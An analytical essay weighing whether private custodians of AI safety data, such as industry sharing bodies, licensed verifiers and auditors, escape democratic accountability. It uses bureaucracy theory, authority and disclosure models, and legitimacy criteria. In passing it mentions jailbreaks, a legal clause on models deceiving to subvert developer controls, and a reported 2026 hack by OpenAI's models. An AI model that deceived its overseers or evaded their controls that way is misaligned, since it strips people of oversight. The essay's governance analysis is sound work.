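# Do non-state custodians of AI safety data become unaccountable power centers?

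## What a non-state custodian of AI safety data is

AI safety data is non-public information about an AI system's dangerous capabilities, the ways its safeguards fail, its test results and the incidents it has caused. The companies that develop AI systems produce most of this information and share some of it with outsiders. A non-state custodian is a private, industry or non-profit body that receives such data from developers and decides who else sees it. Some proposals for governing AI would send the most sensitive facts to these bodies rather than to the government or the public. Critics object that giving decisive information to a private body moves concentrated power away from elected oversight without reducing it, an objection that may be called the relocation argument.

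The dispute has some urgency at the end of 2026. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one for hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Their auditors will presumably learn things about the models that voters and most legislators do not know. If an auditor learns something alarming and keeps quiet, who can make it explain itself, and what happens if it refuses?

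### What the data contains, and who should have it

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit through which leading AI developers share safety and security information. Its members exchange information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), and threats, such as methods for stealing or tampering with a model. They also share information about "capabilities of concern", which, according to the FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's capacity to act on its own. Incident reports and the details of safeguards are also AI safety data, since anyone who knows how a filter works is more likely to get around it.

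Full publication would let any researcher check a developer's claims, but it would also give anyone a working jailbreak, possibly before the developer has a fix. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a disclosure law for developers of the most advanced models, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of AI laws and commitments, that even the safety plans developers publish are often redacted.

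One problem with the obvious alternative, telling only the government, is that the government may suppress what it learns. In late 2024, outside experts tried to break AI systems in an exercise for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They wrote a report on the vulnerabilities they found, but the government never published it, as a participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. NIST declined to comment.

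Misuse is harder to document, and people fear it mostly because of what officials could do. An agency that alone knows how well a model breaks into computers could use the model for its own operations, or pressure a company it dislikes. Officials have the means to act. In June 2026 the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). That may have been entirely right, but outsiders can't tell without the facts behind the decision. In August the White House also declined to publish its framework for vetting new models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller AI companies were unhappy too (Nolan 2026, *Washington is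 keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Private bodies have some practical advantages. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time because private firms do the frontier research and it moves faster than regulation. Companies also tell each other less when they fear that candor will bring a penalty or a lawsuit, which is the Frontier Model Forum's main argument for a protected channel. Neither advantage justifies leaving the government out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends an arrangement in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence while public bodies check it, and adds that California must still ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

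### Four kinds of custodian

An industry sharing body belongs to the companies whose data it handles, and it does not grade anyone. When a member reports a vulnerability or a dangerous capability, the other members use the information to protect their own systems. The FMF works this way under a voluntary agreement.

A licensed verifier is a private body that a government has approved to assess developers or their systems against safety standards. It sees whatever its client and its license allow, which may be a great deal, and it delivers an opinion. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will designate these bodies as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

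An independent evaluator does similar work without the license. The developer invites it in, and a contract sets what it may see and publish. The access can be broad. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. The data can also be very sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, would have auditors examine the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

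The private regulator under state supervision has the broadest powers. It writes rules for its industry, checks whether firms follow them and punishes those that do not, but a government agency can overrule it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers, is an example. For AI, such regulators are still only a proposal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for several private bodies to compete in writing technical standards and in auditing and monitoring developers. The plan draws heavily on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's idea of "regulatory markets", in which private regulators would set written requirements and penalize violations.

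These kinds overlap. An auditor that a company hires under the White House accord is an independent evaluator. If California later designates the same auditor, it becomes a licensed verifier, with the same staff and perhaps the same client.

### Holding, certifying and making rules

Arguments about custodians often conflate three different powers. A custodian that holds information knows something and controls who else learns it. One that certifies declares that a developer or a model meets a standard. One that makes binding rules tells developers what they must do, with penalties for noncompliance. An industry sharing body only holds information, and only a private regulator makes binding rules. Evaluators and licensed verifiers hold information and can also certify. An evaluator's certificate is backed only by its own reputation, while a licensed verifier's is also backed by the state's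 judgment that the verifier is competent.

In practice the boundaries are blurred. A certificate that no law requires becomes nearly compulsory once insurers or large customers insist on it. Courts can add to the pressure. Under California's verifier law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer that skips the audit therefore gives up evidence it might have used in its defense.

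Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They find that no structure today connects the three, and that independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop it. A verifier cannot stop a model by withholding its certificate either, unless a law makes release depend on that certificate. A private regulator could stop a model if its supervisors gave it that authority.

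### Accountability, legitimacy and capture

Whether a custodian is unaccountable depends on what accountability means. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the common use of the word for almost any virtue in an institution. The actor is the person or organization whose conduct is in question, and the forum is whoever calls for an explanation, such as a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

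Accountability requires all of these elements. A custodian that posts an annual report on its website is transparent, but no particular forum is examining it. One that consults widely before it acts is responsive, but accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done.

Some scholars think accountability requires only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens adds that a sanction must be possible, because that separates being held to account from passing on information as one pleases. The sanction could be a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and the forum doesn't have to impose it. An ombudsman with no power to punish can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens also allows the obligation to be informal or self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, so a custodian could meet his definition without any statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues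 draw a similar distinction. They write that a record of who decided what provides answerability, and becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, institutional change or a sanction.

AI safety data involves two accountability relationships. A developer may be accountable to a custodian, and the custodian may or may not be accountable to anyone. The relocation argument concerns the second relationship. The weak point is likely to be the questioning, because a forum that has never heard of a finding cannot ask what became of it.

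Legitimacy is a body's right to make decisions that others have reason to accept, not just its ability to make them. An overseer is captured when it serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because a verifier that is paid by the companies it judges, and whose staff hope to work for them one day, can sincerely come to share their views. A captured body may still file every report on time, and a panel of widely respected experts may not be accountable to anyone.

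### A biological-weapon finding on four routes

Suppose that a large Californian developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives real help with making a biological weapon. With the model's help, people with ordinary laboratory training can complete a step that normally takes an expert. About thirty employees know. The managers could delay the release, retrain the model to refuse, or put filters around it, but they do none of these things. This imaginary developer is subject to the actual rules for large developers in California.

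If the developer publishes the finding in full, everyone can learn of it, including people who would like to make such a weapon. They cannot use the model yet, but they learn that such help is possible, and thieves learn which model is worth stealing. But legislators, biosecurity experts and rival companies can also respond, and they can notice later if the developer does nothing. No other route makes inaction as easy to notice. The developer has no duty to publish, however, while it keeps the model in-house. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of such assessments only when it deploys a new model. The developer may redact what it must to protect public safety or its trade secrets, but it must describe the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

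Reporting a finding to a government agency keeps it from attackers, but the agency may never hear of it. California's SB 53 treats expert-level help with a biological weapon as a potential "catastrophic risk" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. But the duty to report within 15 days applies only to "critical safety incidents", and a worrying test result is not one. Some harm must already have happened, unless the model has used deception to subvert its developer's controls. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A test of what customers might do with the model after release could well fall outside that requirement. The law's narrow definitions have already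 excluded one serious case, the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The rules may widen, since *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations.

Apart from the statute, there are only companies' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy for a model that poses an unmitigated risk to public safety: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The reviewers marked it down for vagueness.

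If the summary reaches the Office of Emergency Services, a few officials with a need to know will read it. SB 53 does not let them delay the release, although the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the developer has broken its own published safety framework. Federal officials have stronger tools, as Anthropic's experience in June showed. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. Officials may forward incident reports to the Legislature and must publish anonymized figures about incidents every year, but SB 53 has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries. If the officials file the summary and forget it, a legislator would have to know already what to ask for to find it.

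In an industry body, the finding would count as a capability of concern. Safety staff at rival firms would learn of it and could test their own models for the same problem, perhaps sooner than any official could act, but they could not make the developer do anything. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits recipients to a list of safety and security uses, such as better safeguards and better evaluations, and alerting a regulator is not on the list. The Forum also asks that sharing should not inadvertently trigger duties to report, because companies would then share less, as they probably would. But this leaves rival firms as the only outsiders who could notice that the developer did nothing, and each of them has shared secrets of its own through the same body.

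A licensed verifier learns of the finding only if the developer has hired one, and California doesn't require developers to do so. The verifier can examine the test, compare the developer's precautions with the danger and refuse a favorable opinion, but the developer can release the model anyway. The developer pays the verifier's fee, which is not allowed to depend on the result. The verifier's annual report to the state and the Legislature must cover its methods and any changes in its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to include what the verifier found at a particular client, according to the text in GovBuddy. The state has until January 2028 to write procedures for suspending or terminating a verifier, for instance over a misrepresentation in an audit report or a conflict of interest, but it would need a reason to investigate before it could use them in this case.

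The employees who ran the test still know about the finding, whichever route it takes. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for such risks who go to the attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. That ban applies to developers, so a custodian's employee who sees that no one acts on the finding would have to rely on whatever protection more general law provides.

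## How holding information can become power: the theoretical argument

Max Weber, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, argued in *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968) that officials get much of their power from knowing things their masters do not. He thought any master, whether a monarch, a parliament or a people voting in referendums, was like a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials.

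Officials then widen the gap by keeping what they know secret. Weber conceded that diplomats, generals and firms with competitors need some secrecy, but he thought officials kept far more secret than their work required. They fight a parliament's attempts to gather expert knowledge through its own investigations, because a "poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament" suits them. An absolute monarch is no better off. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, but his officials ignored them. Weber thought a constitutional king often had more influence over the administration than an absolute one, because public criticism helped him control the experts.

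Weber counted private offices as well as public ones as bureaucracies, and he thought a secret was safer in a company's books than in a public authority's files. This is a reason to doubt that a private custodian would be more transparent than a ministry. But he also denied that being indispensable is enough to give a group power. Slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. So a custodian of AI safety data might be indispensable and still powerless, unless there is some way for its knowledge to affect other people's decisions.

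### The relocation argument in steps

Applied to AI safety data, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some important decisions about AI, such as whether to allow a model's release, turn on facts that few people outside the developer know.
2. When the people with the right to decide do not know the facts, whoever does know them largely controls the decision.
3. If developers send the facts to a custodian and not to the government, officials and legislators will not know them.
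4. No elected body can make the custodian explain what it did with the facts, or penalize it.
5. If the government had received the facts, elected bodies could have made it explain itself.

Conclusion: sending the facts to a custodian moves power over these decisions away from elected oversight and does not reduce it.

Only the premise that knowledge brings control is theoretical, and it holds only under certain conditions. The other premises are empirical, and whether they hold depends on the custodian. For example, a verifier whose files a legislative committee can open is in a different position from an industry body whose members have promised each other confidentiality.

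Whether custody relocates power also depends on what one compares it with, so two people could agree about everything a custodian does and still disagree about whether power has moved. The developer always knows the facts, since it produced them. If it would otherwise report them to the government, custody diverts them from officials who would have had them. If it would otherwise tell nobody, which the law often allows, a custodian adds a second holder and slightly weakens the developer's control over the facts.

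### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Their examples come mostly from companies, where top executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. The model also fits a government that has the right to decide about an AI system and a custodian that knows more about the system.

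The government can choose among several courses of action that look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would turn out very badly. The government learns how good each one is with probability E, and the custodian learns the same with probability e. If the government knows the facts, it picks the course it likes best, whatever the custodian recommends. If only the custodian knows them, it recommends its own favorite. The government accepts, because a blind choice could be much worse and the two sides' interests overlap enough to make the recommendation worth following. If neither knows, the government takes no action. So the custodian in effect decides whenever it knows the facts and the government does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

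Suppose the government knows the facts in 10% of cases (E = 0.1) and the custodian in 80% (e = 0.8). The custodian then decides 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases, though it has no right to decide any of them. Now suppose developers also send their data directly to the government, which employs people who can read it, and E rises to 0.6. The custodian's share falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%.

The right to overrule a custodian gives a government little power if the government rarely knows the facts. The right matters only when both sides know them, because a side that knows nothing goes along with the other. If the government knows the facts in 10% of cases (E = 0.1), both sides know them in just 8%, so giving the custodian the formal right to decide would raise the share of cases it decides only from 72% to 80%. With E = 0.6, both sides know the facts in 48% of cases, and the right to overrule becomes valuable.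 A legislature that gives an agency a veto over a custodian but no data therefore gives it little power.

This example holds e fixed, but in the full model e depends on E because learning takes effort. The custodian's marginal gain from raising e is (1 − E)b, where b is what it gains from getting its way, so it makes less effort when the government is more likely to know the facts and choose for itself. The government also makes less effort to learn the facts when it expects the custodian to know them. If, for illustration, e is proportional to 1 − E, it falls from 0.8 to about 0.36 as E rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

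| | Government decides, knowing the facts | Custodian decides in effect | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.1, e = 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.8 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.36 | 60% | 14% | 26% |

The custodian loses even more power than in the simple calculation, but it also finds out less, and the share of cases in which neither side knows the facts rises from 18% to 26%. A government that worries about missed dangers might not accept that. Aghion and Tirole point out that closer monitoring has this drawback only where the agent has to discover something new. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement, it improves behavior. Custodians have duties of both kinds. Checking whether a custodian passes on the reports it receives should do no harm, but second-guessing its every judgment about an unfamiliar danger might.

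The 72% figure also does not measure harm. In a simple version of the model, the two sides prefer the same course with probability α. If α is 0.9, about 7% of all cases end with the custodian getting a result that an informed government would not have chosen. If α is 0.5, the share is 36%. A custodian that the industry has captured has a low α, so its control over decisions is worth worrying about.

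In the model, a custodian that shares what it knows helps the government investigate, which raises E and reduces the custodian's control. The custodian gains on balance only if β, the fraction of its best outcome that it can expect when an informed government decides, is greater than e. If e = 0.8, it gains only if it can expect more than 80% of its best outcome. A custodian that nobody can overrule never loses by sharing, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would survive in richer versions of the model. These results are a respectable argument for a protected channel and a good reason not to make the custodian the government's only source.

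Overload and haste make the problem worse. A superior learns less about each subordinate when she has more of them to supervise, and she is more likely to accept a proposal after a cursory look when a decision is due sooner. An agency with a handful of technical staff and a week before a model's release faces both problems.

The theoretical model assumes that nothing happens when nobody knows the facts. This assumption fits AI badly because a developer in California can release an AI system without anyone's approval. A custodian that wants the release to go ahead can therefore keep quiet instead of recommending it.

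### Why silence is hard to police

Officials could respond by treating silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this can work. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can conceal what he knows about a product but cannot lie about it. Milgrom's other example is a regulated firm facing its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman holds back is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

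Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the process with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, observers will assume that a silent student has the mean of the silent group, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 therefore do better to reveal theirs. The mean of the silent group then falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too, and so on down to the bottom.

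This unraveling stops partway if some students have no grades to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers sit on news whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. In the model that grew out of his paper, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager knows anything. Let p be the probability that someone is uninformed and cannot prove it. People with results above some cutoff T reveal them, and the rest hide among the uninformed. The cutoff has to equal the average result of everyone who is silent:

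T = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T)m(T)] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)]

Here μ is the overall average, F(T) is the share of results below the cutoff, and m(T) is the average of those low results.

Suppose a quarter of the same students have not received their grades yet. Students who know their grades then stay silent if those grades are below about 2.67. Half of the silent students have no grades yet and would average 3.0, while the other half are hiding grades that average 2.33. The best guess about a silent student is therefore 2.67, so no one with a lower grade gains by revealing it. A third of the students who know their grades can hide them. Even if only one student in a hundred lacks grades, about 9% of the rest can hide theirs.

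A custodian of AI safety data can usually hide bad results because officials cannot tell why it is silent. Suppose the custodian is funded by developers' fees and wants officials to think well of the developers' models. When officials hear nothing about a new model, the tests may have gone well, the developer may never have sent the results, or the custodian may be withholding a terrible result. Officials cannot punish every silence as if the custodian were withholding such a result, since most of the time it won't be.

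Proof of receipt removes much of the custodian's excuse. If the custodian must log the sender, date, model and kind of finding for every submission, and an outside overseer can read the log, the custodian can no longer claim that it never received a file. The log need not contain anything dangerous, because the overseer can ask about a file without knowing what is in it. The custodian could leave a submission out of a log that only it keeps, so the developer should send a copy of the receipt straight to the overseer. Preferably, the receipt would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file so that nobody can swap in a different one later.

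A custodian can have a file that nobody on its staff has read or understood, so the log should also record who opened it and what they concluded. The same problem can occur between the developer and the custodian if nobody knows whether the developer ran the test at all. Requiring developers to run certain tests on a fixed schedule would deal with that.

Disclosure also has to have little downside, which is often not the case when the finding concerns a biological weapon. In Smith's example, if speaking up is as bad for a student as losing 0.2 grade points, everyone below 2.4 stays silent, even when everyone knows they all have grades. A log does not solve this, but a secure channel to a few cleared officials would reduce the downside.

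Finally, the audience has to be as skeptical as the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with an experiment in which one player could reveal or withhold information and another had to act on what they received. Informed players revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An agency that deals with a few AI models a year, and seldom learns the truth about the ones it heard nothing about, gets very little feedback. The agency also needs some way to penalize silence, as buyers in the theoretical models do by paying less when a seller keeps quiet. If it suspects the worst but does nothing, a custodian has no reason to disclose.

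### A custodian cannot coerce anyone

Custodians can have power even though most cannot fine, arrest or close down anybody. The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has no formal powers either, yet it decides 72% of cases in the example. Defenders of private custody can rightly point to the lack of formal powers when no official decision depends on what the custodian says. If an industry body tells its members about a new jailbreak and they repair their filters, it has not influenced anyone's use of public power. The defense also works where officials could not have stopped a release even if they had known everything, as under California's SB 53, because the power then lies with the developer whether or not there is a custodian.

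Officials who have the right to decide can protect themselves by refusing to act on a recommendation without evidence. Aghion and Tirole note that if some options would do real damage, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until her subordinate shows her evidence she can verify that rules those options out. A verifier would then have to show officials the test results that rule out, say, help with a biological weapon, not just a certificate. This requires a law that makes release depend on approval, and officials who can understand the results.

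A non-state custodian's lack of coercive power limits the worst harm it can do. If it abuses its position, it might help a dangerous model reach the market or keep a harmless one off it, but it cannot prosecute its critics. A government with the same information can do all three. Moving custody to a private body may therefore give that body control over a decision without all the powers that made the government dangerous, so the claim that the move leaves power undiminished is too strong.

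### Several holders could check one another

Weber described rulers who kept experts in check by having them argue with one another before a council. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances for AI on a larger scale, among the people, the state, companies and AI systems, and counts power over knowledge as a separate kind of power. For safety data, the equivalent would be several custodians that watch each other and the government.

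Having more than one custodian should limit this power if the custodians hold the same facts and have different reasons to keep quiet. Suppose each of two custodians would bury a given finding with probability 0.5. If they choose independently, both bury it 25% of the time. If both depend on fees from the same developers and would bury the same findings, both bury it 50% of the time. And if they hold data about different developers, they don't check each other, and each has a smaller monopoly.

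Adding overseers can reduce oversight, because each one leaves the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole analyze several superiors who share the benefit of catching a bad proposal. Suppose a single superior would learn the facts 60% of the time. If two superiors replace her and each gets half the benefit, at least one of them learns the facts only about 41% of the time, assuming that the cost of looking rises with the square of the effort and that the subordinate's effort does not change. With a different cost curve, adding superiors does help. A subordinate may also play superiors off against each other. A custodian could do that with agencies that disagree, and a developer with custodians that compete for its business.

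Weber's councils were also slow, and rulers dropped them once they wanted quick and unambiguous decisions. Officials would probably want such decisions during a serious AI incident.

### Elected officials may themselves be the danger

The vulnerability report that the US government never published is one reason to doubt the relocation argument's premise that the facts are safer with people who answer to voters. Voters cannot punish officials for withholding a finding if they never learn it exists, and the officials with the most to gain from a model that breaks into computers are in the executive branch. If the government would keep the facts just as secret as a private body would, there is no elected oversight to lose by moving them to one.

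Critics of private custody can argue that it gives little protection from the state. The state can compel a private holder to hand over its data, as American officials did with SWIFT, the bank messaging network, after the attacks of September 2001. The holder may also cooperate willingly, since a licensed verifier needs its license and an auditor may hope for government contracts. Both holders and officials may prefer that legislators not ask who knew what. Weber saw a similar alliance in constitutional monarchies, where ruler and officials had a common interest in resisting the party leaders in parliament. Such an alliance is worse for the public than open custody by the government, because the executive has the facts and can pretend that it doesn't.

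The answer is a good one, but it concerns secret access. If a custodian must tell a court or a legislative committee about every demand for its data, the executive can still get the data, but the court or committee will know. Without such a rule, private custody would stop careless officials but not determined ones.

Fear of the executive is a reason to divide information among institutions that do not answer to the same person, but it is not a reason to prefer private ones. A legislature's audit office could also prevent the executive from being the only holder of the information, and voters could hold legislators responsible for that office. One of the institutions might be private, but whether it has a right to its influence is a separate question of legitimacy.

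### Conditions that an outsider can check

The theory implies different results for different arrangements, and most of the relevant features are visible to someone who has never seen the data.

| What to check | Custody should concentrate power if | Custody should divide power if |
|---|---|---|
| Who else receives the data | The custodian is the only recipient outside the developer | A public body also receives it directly and has staff who can read it |
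| Who knows what has arrived | Only the custodian does | An outside overseer reads a log and gets receipts from developers |
| What happens if the custodian says nothing | The release goes ahead | The release waits for evidence |
| How many custodians there are | One, or several with separate data or the same source of income | Several with the same data and different sources of income |
| How long officials have | Too little time to check a recommendation | Enough time to test it themselves |
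| How the executive gets access | In secret | With notice to a court or the legislature |

An arrangement can fall on different sides in different rows, and some rows matter more than others. Giving a competent public body direct access to the data probably matters most, because it reduces the custodian's real authority even if the custodian is captured and stays silent. A log would do much less if no one competent could follow it up.

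Nobody can measure E and e for a real custodian, but Aghion and Tirole suggest some rougher signs of who has real authority. One is how often superiors overrule their subordinates. An agency that has accepted two hundred verifier opinions in a row either agrees with the verifier or cannot judge its work. If its officials can't give their own reasons for accepting the last few, they probably cannot judge it. The count can mislead, because a custodian that expects a rejection may not make the recommendation at all. Another sign is whom people try to influence. If the developers' lobbyists spend their time with the custodian and very little with the agency, the custodian probably makes the decisions.

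## What makes an unelected body legitimate and accountable

A custodian that in effect decides whether a model is released may still hold that influence legitimately. Most people accept the rulings of judges they didn't choose, and few would want to vote on an air-crash investigator's findings, but people need a reason to accept either.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. A custodian can easily have the first without the second, because its good reputation may depend on nobody having seen its files.

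Legitimacy also gives people what philosophers call content-independent reasons to go along with a decision, which hold whether or not they think the decision is correct. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules has such a reason to follow even a silly one. When a custodian keeps a finding secret, the public can have only this kind of reason to go along with its decision, because people can judge the custodian but not a decision about facts they have not seen.

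### Participation, results and fair procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people, mostly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from policies that work well for them. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the people making decisions between the vote and the result are effective, accountable, transparent and open to the groups concerned.

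Good results can partly make up for a lack of participation, and strong participation can make up for mediocre results. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) argues that fair procedure, by contrast, cannot make up for bad results or low participation, but that bad procedure casts doubt on both the results and the participation.

Voters do not choose a custodian of AI safety data, so its defenders have to point to results, such as vulnerabilities that developers repaired quickly because a competitor warned them. But outsiders can seldom see these results, because an attack that never happened leaves little evidence and the custodian keeps the records. Outsiders can check its procedures more easily, but on Schmidt and Wood's account procedures are not enough. A custodian could strengthen its case by publishing some results after a delay or in aggregate, such as the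 typical number of days between a warning and a repair. It could also get its mandate from a legislature, which would give voters at least an indirect say.

### Criteria that do not require an election

Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules across borders although no world electorate exists.

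Minimal moral acceptability means that the body does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. A custodian that knowingly helped a developer conceal a lethal danger would probably fail this test. One that merely did less than it could have is harder to judge. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty because it has the means and nobody else is acting. An industry body that agreed only to circulate jailbreaks does not necessarily have a duty to warn the nation.

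Comparative benefit means that the body provides something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not involve excessive disruption or expense. Defenders of private custody usually compare it with developers disclosing nothing, and it is clearly better than that. A fairer comparison is with a public agency that has a secure channel and a legal promise not to punish companies for what they report. If developers would tell such an agency just as much, there is much less reason to prefer the custodian.

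Institutional integrity means that a body's conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. Under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food program, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to pay for humanitarian goods while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane thought the most damning charge was that UN bodies had ignored the UN's own accountability procedures. A custodian would fail similarly if it promised to alert every member to a serious vulnerability and then made exceptions for the largest members.

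The more of these criteria a body meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. None is necessary, since people might reasonably put up with a flawed body if the alternatives were much worse. But outsiders usually lack the information to apply the criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also look at whether the body provides that information. If it persistently refuses, they presume it is illegitimate. They compare the public to someone buying a used car, who is right to suspect the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car.

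A custodian's files describe how to get around safeguards, and it will cite this as a reason to refuse disclosure. This is a good reason to withhold facts about the models but a poor one to withhold facts about the custodian, because outsiders could learn how many reports arrived, how long each one waited and how often the custodian went against a paying member without learning anything useful to an attacker. If the custodian handles only five or six developers, even a bare count may reveal which of them had the problem. Publishing the figures later would help, as would letting a cleared inspector see the details.

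Unlike the World Trade Organization, a private American custodian works in a country with an electorate, so it has less excuse for not answering to one. Buchanan and Keohane presume that even a global body is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states. Within one country, the natural equivalent is approval by a legislature that can later withdraw it.

### Seven mechanisms of accountability

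World Bank officials think they are accountable because they answer to the governments that set up and fund the Bank, while critics think the Bank is unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its loans affect. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) attributes such disagreements to two models of accountability. In the delegation model, those who entrusted a body with power are entitled to hold it to account, while in the participation model, those affected by its decisions are. An industry custodian that answers to its members but not to the public is therefore accountable under the delegation model and unaccountable under the participation model, so the custodian and its critics can both be right.

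Both models concern what happens after a decision. Impeachment is therefore a form of accountability, while a veto is a check because it can stop an action beforehand. With a dangerous AI system, judgment after the fact may come too late, although the prospect of it can make people more careful. Bovens's definition, which includes a duty to explain and possible consequences, fits all seven mechanisms that Grant and Keohane identify.

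Hierarchical accountability operates inside an organization, where superiors can discipline or remove a subordinate. A custodian therefore needs managers who would notice if an analyst set aside an alarming report. Strict need-to-know rules can prevent this, because if the board may not see the report, the analyst who set it aside also controls what the board hears about it.

In supervisory accountability, one organization oversees another, as governments oversee the World Bank through its executive board. A custodian would need an agency or legislative committee above it with the power to restrict its work or dismiss its head. The supervisor would also need cleared staff who choose which files to open, because otherwise the custodian would choose what the supervisor sees.

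A funder can demand reports and cut the budget, and this fiscal accountability helped the English Parliament gain power in the seventeenth century. An industry body is funded by its members, so the mechanism works well but makes the custodian answer to the developers. Public money would add a funder with other interests, but secrecy would still favor the developers. They know what they submitted and can tell whether the custodian acted on it, while a public funder may get only an annual report.

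Legal accountability requires duties that a court can enforce and someone entitled to bring the case. Courts decide only whether the body obeyed the law. A person harmed by an AI system may never discover that a custodian had a warning on file. A judge can examine secret documents in private, but only after someone has learned enough to sue.

Investors and consumers impose market accountability when they take their money elsewhere. The public buys nothing from a custodian, but insurers and large customers could refuse certificates from a verifier with a poor record. They would need rival verifiers to choose from and a way to compare them. If every test result is confidential, insurers can't tell a strict verifier from a lax one, but developers can, and they may prefer the lax one.

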